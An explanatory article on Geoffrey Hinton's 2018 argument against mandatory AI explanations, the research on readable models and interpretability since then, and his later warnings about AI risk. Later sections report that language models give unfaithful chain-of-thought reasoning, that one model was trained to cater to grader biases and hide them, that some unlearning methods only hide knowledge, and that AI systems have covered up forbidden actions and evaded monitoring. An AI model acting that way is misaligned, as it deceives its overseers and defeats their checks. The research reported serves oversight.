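# Geoffrey Hinton on explaining AI: the 2018 Wired interview and his views since 2023

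## The 2018 interview and the argument over mandatory explanations

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, born in London in 1947. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. He taught at the University of Toronto and worked at Google for ten years. Fortune (2024) reported that he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without corporate constraints.

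In December 2018, while still at Google, Hinton told Wired that regulators should not require AI systems to be able to explain themselves. Since 2023 he has warned that AI may escape human control, and has called for far more research into keeping it safe. Whether these positions contradict each other depends on what people want when they ask for an explanation, and on how these systems acquire knowledge.

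### How a network learns

A toy network has to recognise a handwritten 2 from three pixels. It treats an inked pixel as 1 and a blank one as 0, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. The closer the total is to 1, the stronger the network's prediction that the digit is a 2. If the weights start at 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and the first training image is a 2 with ink on the first and third pixels, the total is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is 0.9 too low. Training then adds a tenth of that error to the weights of the inked pixels, so the first rises to 0.29 and the third to −0.01. The second stays at 0.5 because its pixel was blank. The same image now scores 0.28. After thousands of images, the weights settle at values that tell 2s from other digits about as well as three pixels allow.

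Real networks stack many such sums in layers, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how each weight in the stack affected the error. Its merit, as Hinton told the writer Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), is that it improves all the weights at once, which makes it much faster than an evolutionary search. (He also told Ford that others had invented it earlier and that he got too much credit for it.)

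Nothing in this process gives a weight a meaning. Even in the toy network, 0.29 is the result of past corrections, not a statement like "2s have a curved top". With a billion weights, an engineer can print out every one, repeat the arithmetic exactly, and still be unable to say why the network classified a photograph as a pedestrian. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard between two things experts may be unable to explain, namely how the training data produced the weights and why, given those weights, a particular input leads to a particular output. A person affected by a decision cares mostly about the second.

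### Two demands under one word

When a bank refuses a woman a loan, she and a scientist who studies the bank's network may both ask why. She wants the reason for that one decision, such as her income, her postcode or a mistake in her file, while the scientist wants to know how the network works in general.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) offers a usable definition of the explanation the woman demanded. An explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the outcome, by answering at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. None of these requires reading the model's weights. For example, the bank can run her application again with a higher income and see whether the decision changes.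 The group, which included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, concluded that the kinds of explanation the law already asks of people should generally be feasible for AI, though sometimes onerous.

The scientist's demand is much harder to meet. Research on it is called interpretability, while explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, which causes some of the disagreement over Hinton's remarks.

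### What Hinton said

A year earlier, at a Reuters event in Toronto on 4 December 2017, Hinton said AI's spread into regulated industries was "going to be a big issue", according to PYMNTS's *Google Predicts AI Will Be An Issue For Regulators*. The article's writer, not Hinton, observed that developers cannot tell regulators exactly how a self-taught network works.

Tom Simonite of Wired interviewed Hinton at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal. Hinton said he was not an expert on social policy, but that he did have relevant technical expertise on whether regulators should insist that developers can explain how their AI systems work. "I think that would be a complete disaster," he said. Swofford and Champod (2021) quote the interview at length in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, because forensic scientists face the same problem in court.

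Hinton gave two reasons for opposing mandatory explanations. The first was that people can't fully explain their own decisions. Employers hire partly on things they can measure and partly on gut feelings, and they have no idea how the gut feelings work, so if you ask them to explain, "you are forcing them to make up a story". The second was that training leaves a network with a billion numbers, and if any simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. Asked how people should then trust such systems, Hinton argued for performance-based regulation, saying "You should regulate them based on how they perform." He proposed running experiments to see whether a system is biased, or whether it kills fewer people than a human driver would, and rating it lower if it keeps getting into difficulties, as one would a person.

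His two reasons apply to different demands for explanation. The pedestrian argument is strong against demands to explain how the system works in general. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) makes a similar point mathematically. It defines κ_f(δ) as the complexity of the simplest explanation of an AI system *f* that stays within a tolerated error δ. A rule that demands explanations with complexity below *k* and error below δ is impossible to obey whenever *k* < κ_f(δ). This bound does not rule out rougher explanations, which can still be useful. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes a rebuttal that cites the ideal gas law, which simplifies real gases but still helps people understand them. The hiring argument, by contrast, is about the reason for a single decision. A regulator could accept everything Hinton said about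 pedestrians and still require the bank to tell the woman whether her postcode counted against her.

*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) describes one way the disaster could come about. If regulators or insurers demand an explanation before anyone may use a system, the demand will in many cases amount to a ban. But the paper also expresses doubt that citizens would accept self-driving cars on an assurance that the cars are really safe even though nobody can explain them.

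Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge, whom Swofford and Champod also quote, immediately called Hinton's stance dangerous. Roff argued that technology is not value neutral and that people whose work needs legislation should think about that at the design stage. This is a fair criticism of Hinton's disclaimer about social policy, but it doesn't address his claim about explanations. Papazoglou later disputed that claim in *AI and the end of reason*, warning of "an era of the absurd" unless regulators insist on explainable AI.

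Hinton also had defenders. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* argued that most Western countries already have laws against discrimination, which apply whatever the medium, and that a lender who needs to give reasons can run a second, simpler algorithm to supply them. But Weld and Bansal, in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), had already noted that a separate explanatory model inherently differs from the way the AI system operates. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing in Science in 2021, called the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold", because the reasons they offer need not be the actual reasons. Like Hinton, Babic's group concluded that regulators should look at how a medical system performs in the hands of its intended users, and should ask for clinical trials of riskier devices.

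### People make up stories too

Hinton demonstrates this argument in *A recipe to save lives*, a University of Toronto article about his campaign to interest doctors in neural networks. He writes a 2 on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a 2. Whatever features people name, he says, he can show them a 2 that has none of them. Radiologists reading a scan are in the same position. Research in psychology gives his argument some support. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite 1977 work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how inaccurate people are when they give reasons after the fact, and *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, which discusses Hinton's argument, cites a study in which half of the medical students relied on intuition to make a diagnosis.

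It may still make sense to require explanations of machines. Society often requires them of people, even though people's explanations are unreliable. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, it does so only when the decision affects somebody else, knowing whether it was wrong would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. Newly qualified doctors have to explain every diagnosis to a colleague, but experienced doctors don't, because they would then see fewer patients.

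Hinton's example, hiring, is awkward for his argument. Under American law, an employer can be required to explain its decisions if statistics show that they disproportionately exclude one race or gender. The employer may well invent an explanation, but a court can check it against the other applicants' files, and an explanation that fails this check is evidence against the employer. If machines should be treated like people, they should face the same requirement, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues accordingly recommended holding AI, for now, to a standard similar to the human one. Hinton's comparison between people and networks is an argument against requiring an explanation for everything, but a weak one against requiring explanations when there are grounds for suspicion.

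Another reply is that even though the brain is a black box, one can at least question the person. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes that a patient can probe a doctor's decision and ask about the parts that matter to her. This has some value even if the doctor is inventing the explanation, since a follow-up question can expose the invention. But an investigator can test a network in a way that would be impossible with a hiring manager, by running the same case a thousand times and changing one detail each time.

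### The surgeon with the 90 per cent success rate

The case for judging AI by its results rather than its explanations is most persuasive in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019, and *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) sets out the conclusion they suggest, that if doctors may rely on an unexplained drug, they may also rely on an unexplained AI that is generally reliable. London went further, calling a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "simply a lethal prejudice", a claim that *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes and disputes.

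Older evidence also supports this view. Swofford and Champod report that the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in 1954 and found that the formulas consistently did better. A review of 136 studies in 2000 found that the formulas had an average advantage of about 10 per cent.

Defenders of unexplained models often reduce the argument to a choice between surgeons. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reports the usual form in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022): would you rather be operated on by a machine with a success rate of 90 per cent, or by a doctor with a rate of 80 per cent? The doctor fails ten more patients in every hundred, and anyone who forbids the machine for lack of an explanation has to justify those additional failures.

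Mayo replies that it depends where the rates come from, since the human surgeon may have treated the hardest cases. In an invented example, each surgeon treats a thousand patients, and the hospital sends most of the difficult ones to the human.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 855 successes in 900 (95%) | 45 in 100 (45%) | 900 in 1,000 (90%) |
| Human surgeon | 392 successes in 400 (98%) | 408 in 600 (68%) | 800 in 1,000 (80%) |

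The human does better with both easy and hard patients but still comes out ten points behind overall. A patient who chose by the overall figure would choose wrongly whether her case was easy or hard. Something similar has happened in practice. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told Gulan about a model that seemed almost perfect at predicting whether an embryo would implant, until it turned out that its data included many easy cases for which nobody needed AI.

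A better measurement would fix this. If a trial randomly assigns patients to the two surgeons, the mix of cases evens out, and a ten-point lead would then reflect a difference between the surgeons rather than their patients. So the objection leaves Hinton's principle intact but makes it harder to apply, because what he describes as "you just see how they perform" takes a good deal of work.

The comparison is also based on the assumption that the more accurate surgeon must be the unexplained one. Rudin calls this a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She finds that simple models people can read often do about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or number of arrests. She has suggested a much milder mandate than the one Hinton attacked, under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain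 high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. This rule would allow the black-box surgeon if no readable one could match it. It would probably also allow Hinton's pedestrian detector, because pixels are not meaningful items in her sense. It would mainly affect decisions about parole and credit.

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries to weigh explanation against accuracy. The juries were less inclined to favour explanation in health care than in other settings. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports the preference stated in its title, but its participants had first read that more accurate AI is often less explainable, a claim Rudin disputes.

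### What a success rate leaves out

A system's good overall record does not help someone who believes it got her own case wrong. Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Staff enter 137 factors by hand for each survey. Rudin calculates in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that if one entry in a hundred is wrong, the chance of at least one error in a survey is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75 per cent.

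American courts have had to consider how a defendant can challenge evidence from a program that nobody can read. The answers Swofford and Champod collect support Hinton's position more than one might expect. The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried argues that studies of a program's accuracy can be enough to admit its results. If the defence can show that its case is at or beyond the limits of what those studies covered, the judge should make the manufacturer either hand over the source code or let the defence test the program on similar cases. A neural network's source code would be of little use anyway. Another scholar, Nutter, expects courts to find the process fair if the defendant can challenge the input data and the program is accurate enough. Rodriguez needed that chance to challenge the data. These proposals assume that the defendant has a lawyer and an expert witness, which few people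 have when a bank turns them down.

Hinton's advice on bias was to run experiments, and the best-known discovery of bias in an algorithm was made in roughly that way. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm which health insurers applied to millions of Americans was significantly biased against Black patients, working from outside the algorithm with large and detailed data sets. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), who want more interpretability, say in *Machine learning in medicine* that the work would have been appreciably easier if the team could have seen the algorithm's reasoning, and no doubt they are right. Rudin made a stronger claim in the Gulan interview, that nobody can properly detect bias in a model they cannot read, which is hard to reconcile with what Obermeyer's team did.

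Hidden errors are the more serious difficulty, because they can improve a model's test results. Yoon and colleagues retell the story of a model that separated photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves, apparently without fault, by looking for snow in the background. Its accuracy score did not reveal this. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a medical example in 2015. Researchers had trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could send the others home. One program, which wrote out its findings as rules, had wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A neural network trained on the same records predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers decided against using it on patients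 because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not tell what else it had learned.

Hinton could answer that they had measured the wrong thing. Accuracy on old records measures how well a program predicts what happened under the old treatment, but the question was what would happen if doctors acted on its advice. A trial would have tested that. But the trial would have revealed the error by sending people with asthma home with pneumonia, whereas a researcher found it just by reading the rule. This seems to be the best argument against relying on results alone. It has little to do with what anyone owes the patient, because the people who needed to understand the program were its builders, before they used it. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* makes a related point in discussing the comparison with drugs: hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because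 the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to know how to control.

### What the law asks for

Hinton wanted testing to take the place of explanations, and a United States statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, comes close to doing the reverse. Under a 2016 amendment that Yoon and colleagues describe, much software that advises doctors is exempt from the rigorous testing required of a medical device, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

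European law comes nearer to the mandate he warned against but does not fully impose it. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and, according to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, ideally an explanation of the decision itself. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, writing shortly before it took effect, thought the final text required explanation only in very limited contexts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty for systems it classes as high-risk. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) summarizes Article 13 as calling for enough transparency that users can interpret a system's output, while the system stays accurate. In the loan case the user is the bank, so the developer owes this duty primarily to the bank.

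According to the same paper, it is doubtful that developers can fully comply when their models are complex. By its calculation, the complexity of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the financial data, and with many dimensions the explanation would itself need explaining. To tell the woman whether a higher income would have got her the loan, however, the bank only needs an answer that holds for her application.

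## Hinton's own readable models and later tests of AI explanations

Hinton helped design two kinds of model that people can read, one about a year before the Wired interview and the other about a year and a half after it. The papers describing them report how much accuracy the models lose by being readable, so they help show whether requiring readability would have been the disaster he predicted.

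### A tree that learns from a network

Frosst and Hinton began *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) by explaining why neural networks are hard to understand. Researchers can see which pixels activate a unit in the first layer and how a unit in the last layer affects the answer, but the effect of a unit in between depends on all the other units in its layer. Networks also rely on very many weak patterns in the training data, and nothing in the network shows which of these are accidents of the sample. Frosst and Hinton thought it wise to "abandon the idea" of understanding a network's decisions unit by unit.

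Instead they used the network to train a decision tree, which sorts each image through a series of forks until it arrives at a leaf, and then let the tree make the decisions. At fork *i*, the tree multiplies the pixels *x* by a set of weights *w*ᵢ, adds a constant *b*ᵢ, and turns the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

pᵢ(x) = σ(x·wᵢ + bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The three-pixel image from the earlier example has ink on the first and third pixels. At a fork with weights 2, −1 and 1 and a constant of −1, its total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so it goes right with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. If the next fork sends it right with probability 0.9, it reaches the leaf to the right of that fork with probability 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

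Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. The probability of answer *k* is

Q_k = exp(φ_k) / Σ_j exp(φ_j)

where training sets one number φ for each answer. These probabilities are the same for every image that arrives, which is why Frosst and Hinton called the leaves "bigots". The tree takes its answer from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves would make it marginally more accurate, but an explanation would then have to cover every fork in the tree. With eight levels, that means 255 forks instead of eight.

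In a four-level decision tree for handwritten digits, one fork only has to separate 3s from 8s, and a picture of its weights shows the two patches where added ink would turn a 3 into an 8. Hinton tells doctors that no list of such features can define a 2. The tree's error rate gives some idea of how well such features can distinguish digits.

The network provides better training targets than the labels. For example, an image might be labelled only as a 3, while the network might give it a 90 per cent chance of being a 3 and a 9 per cent chance of being an 8. These probabilities show that this 3 looks rather like an 8. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions, and compared its accuracy with that of a tree trained on the labels alone.

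| | Tree alone | Tree trained with the network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcomes of Connect 4 games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Capital letters, described by simple measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

On the digits, training the tree on the network's outputs closed about half the gap in accuracy between them, but the tree still made four times as many mistakes as the network. On the letters, it closed only 3 of almost 18 percentage points. A law requiring a full explanation of every classification would have forced developers to accept those extra mistakes, so the results support Hinton's objection to a general mandate. The paper does recommend the tree when it is essential to explain a decision.

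A faithful explanation reports what actually caused a decision. The path through the tree does this only if the tree made the decision. If a bank used the network to decide and the tree to explain, its explanations would be what Babic's group called fool's gold.

### One curve for each fact

The later model suits the loan case better. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, designed it for tables of meaningful items such as age, income or blood pressure. Hinton and Frosst were among the co-authors, as was Rich Caruana, whose team had found the asthma error in the pneumonia records. Each item has its own small network, which receives nothing else, and the model adds up the outputs:

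g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here x₁ to x_K are the facts of the case, f₁ to f_K are the functions the small networks have learned, and β is a baseline. E[y] is the prediction, and g converts it to a scale on which the contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, g is often log(p / (1 − p)).

Each small network has a single input, so anyone can draw it as a curve, for example with income on the horizontal axis and its effect on the score on the vertical axis. If a model has few inputs, all its curves fit on one page. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the curves describe exactly how the model computes its prediction.

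Invented numbers can illustrate the woman's application. The baseline β is 1.4, which corresponds to 80 per cent of borrowers repaying. Her income contributes −0.6, her long credit history +0.3 and her several recent loans −1.5. The total of −0.4 converts to a 40 per cent chance of repayment, and the bank refuses anyone below 50 per cent. The recent loans lowered her total the most. To find out whether a higher income would have helped, a clerk reads the income curve at a higher income, where the contribution might be +0.2. The total rises to +0.4 and the chance of repayment to 60 per cent, so she gets the loan.

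A reader can use the curves to answer all three questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed, including why two similar cases had different outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues compared two applicants in a real credit dataset and found that a long credit history had raised one score, while frequent borrowing and heavy instalment payments had lowered the other.

They also trained a model on the reoffending records of people whom COMPAS had scored. Its curve for race put Black defendants at higher risk than white or Asian ones, which suggested that the records themselves might be biased. They kept race in during training and set its curve to zero afterwards, which made the model somewhat less accurate. If developers remove race before training, the bias is likely to spread to variables correlated with race, where it is harder to find. Hinton had advised looking for bias by experiment, but here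 the possible bias was visible in a graph.

Readable models look much better in these accuracy figures than in those for the tree. For deaths and fraud, a higher score is better and 1 is perfect. For house prices and credit scores, the figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| | Deaths in intensive care | Card fraud | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
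| Simple decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| XGBoost (many trees combined) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The additive model predicted deaths and fraud as well as the ordinary network did, within the margin of error. Its error was about 5 per cent larger on credit scores and 14 per cent larger on house prices. It probably did worse on house prices because it has one curve for longitude and another for latitude, so it can add a premium for being far west to a premium for being far south, but cannot assign a premium to a particular town.

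Because the method adds up a separate effect for each input, it misses effects that come only from combinations. For example, it would miss the danger of two drugs that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Developers could add a few such combinations, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that this might make the model harder to read. They also left images and language to future work. A curve for one pixel in a street scene would be meaningless, so the method does not refute Hinton's pedestrian example.

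His general warning is less well supported. According to a paper he co-wrote, a lender with a table of facts about each applicant could use a fully explainable model and lose at most a few per cent of accuracy. The paper lists challenging an unsuccessful loan application among the uses of such models, and notes that Americans already have a right to an explanation of their credit scores.

### Asking the model

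Language models are too large and too entangled for either method, but they can answer questions about themselves. Hinton had said that people make up a story when they have to explain a gut feeling. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a language model did much the same when explaining how it had done a sum.

The Anthropic team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024. They trained a partial substitute for it, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features influenced which as the model produced an answer. The substitute copies the original imperfectly, so each trace is only a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by interfering with the original. For example, when Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state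 containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and the trace ran through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the trace showed two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and used a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same two calculations.

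Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add in whatever way reduced its errors, and it learned separately to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, so nothing forced its explanations to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson reported a very similar mismatch in people in 1977, and the resemblance supports Hinton's comparison between people and networks.

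The same problem can affect a chain of thought, the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. In one test, the user suggested an answer to a problem and claimed to have worked it out by hand. If the problem needed the square root of 64, Claude wrote 8 whatever the user had suggested, and the trace of its internal computation matched the written working. If it needed the much harder cosine of 23,423, Claude worked backwards from the user's answer. The user had suggested 4 and the next step was to multiply by 5, so Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers varied the suggestion, Claude changed its working to fit. A chain of thought can therefore be accurate in one case and invented in another, and someone who saw only the text would have trouble telling the difference.

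Yet the researchers could tell, because they could examine the calculation as well as the text. In one example, they studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cater to the biases of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. Those other researchers had also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so asking for its reasons was no use. After listing the top law schools in 50 samples, the model urged the user to call 911 about any crime in 42 per cent of them and to vote in another 56 per cent. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features connected with the graders' biases, those figures fell to 6 per cent and zero.

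But they knew what they were looking for, and the examples they published are their successes. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their work shows that Hinton was too pessimistic if he meant that nobody could ever check a network's explanation, but a regulator could not have relied on the method in 2025.

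### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that the field had been too pessimistic about individual neurons, the units that Frosst and Hinton had given up on. Cammarata had helped to create that pessimism. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

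The essay, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presents its argument as a working hypothesis. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. They estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these outputs have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain mysterious. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference is due partly to better tools and partly to how a job is defined. One neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", and Cammarata counts this as natural growth from a single concept. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices.

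Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because a person can understand each part of a model without understanding what the parts do together.

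More careful measurements followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which made the test easy for a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example. Cammarata co-wrote this paper, but Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, reached a similar result with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per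 cent of cases or fewer.

The number of neurons is the more serious difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word fragment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear description, nobody can read that many for every fragment of every answer. Hinton's 2018 point that no simple set of rules could replace the network's billion numbers still looks right, although the numbers are turning out to be more meaningful than he suggested.

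This research gives less support to his proposal to judge systems by their results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Developers usually check it by asking the model questions and seeing whether its score drops. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A regulator who looked only at the scores would have approved those models. Examining neurons helped to reveal the problem. It also helped auditors find behaviours that someone had secretly trained into a model, though trained classifiers usually did better than neurons at the simpler job of spotting harmful text.

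For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand networks completely. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

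One of Anthropic's reasons is that models' outputs and written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what the models are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The team now runs monitors that use a model's internal activity, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

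## What changed Hinton's mind about the danger, 2022 to 2023

When Hinton spoke to Wired in 2018, he thought a machine takeover was a distant problem. In January 2017 he had told the BBVA Foundation, which had just given him an award, that there were "much more important things to worry about in the short term". His main example was autonomous weapons, according to BBVA's *Geoff Hinton*. He imagined someone like Hitler in charge of fleets of small drones, and wanted new agreements like the Geneva Conventions to limit such weapons.

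His objection to military AI was decades old. Metz reports in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (2023) that Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, which then paid for most American AI research. In 2018 he also told Ford that he was worried about people using AI to manipulate voters, and that there should be "lots of regulation", though he said he was no expert on it. He said that whether the rewards of AI would outweigh the harms was a question about social systems, not the technology.

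These were all worries about what people would do with AI, but he had also thought about what AI might do by itself. An older version of Wikipedia's *Geoffrey Hinton* records his opinion that superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental work) seemed more than 50 years away. It also records his warning that less intelligent things have no "good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. When asked in 2015 why he continued his research despite his concerns, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

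In November 2026 Hinton told a Toronto audience that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). That fits what he said to Ford better than it fits the older warning, which he repeated in different words in the same lecture. He evidently knew about the problem of control long before 2023 but did not think it urgent. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for The New Yorker, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton had expected machines to take perhaps a hundred years to get as far as they had by 2023, which would have left plenty of time to sort things out.

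### A project to save electricity

In a CBS interview published in March 2023, while he was still at Google, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers consider regulations on artificial intelligence*. When the interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he first joked that the chance was somewhere between zero and 100 per cent, as *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023* (2023) shows. He then gave the answer that newspapers repeated, that it was "not inconceivable".

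Part of the change had come in 2022. According to Metz, Hinton had thought language models were powerful but inferior to the way people handle language. Then Google and OpenAI built systems that learned from much more text, and he began to think these systems were still worse than the brain in some ways but better in others.

The rest came from work on more energy-efficient computers. Digital computers need a lot of power and very precise manufacture, because every machine has to run a program in exactly the same way. Hinton was considering low-power analog hardware, in which each device has its own quirks and a network learns to exploit them (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). The drawback is that the weights a network learns on one such device are useless on any other, so its knowledge "dies with the hardware", as he put it in a 2022 paper quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*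 (2024). He called this mortal computation. The weights of an ordinary digital network can run on another machine, which makes its knowledge immortal.

Hinton recalled in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel* that in the spring of 2023 he suddenly realised that digital intelligence, though expensive, might be better than the brain. Until then, he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. He guessed that digital intelligence could not have evolved because it uses too much energy, so people had to build it.

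### Ten thousand copies

Hinton thinks digital networks are superior mainly because identical copies can pool what they learn. For example, two computers could each run a copy of the toy network that recognises a handwritten 2 from three pixels, with starting weights of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. Copy A trains on a 2 with ink on the first and third pixels, and copy B on a 2 with ink only on the second. As before, each copy adds a tenth of its error to the weights of the inked pixels. The copies then average their weights.

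| | Weights | Score on A's image | Score on B's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Copy A after training | 0.29, 0.5, −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Copy B after training | 0.2, 0.55, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Both copies after averaging | 0.245, 0.525, −0.055 | 0.19 | 0.525 |

Copy A now does better on B's image, which A has never seen. Averaging halves each gain, but the two copies process twice as many images in the same time. Hinton told the BBC that with 10,000 copies, it is as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned (Fortune, 2023).

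People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a list of the connection strengths in one would be no use to another. They have to use language instead. In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, Hinton estimated that copies of a network with a trillion weights share something like a trillion bits of information each time they synchronise, while a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits. At ten bits a second, his optimistic figure for conversation, a person would have to talk for more than 3,000 years to pass on a trillion bits.

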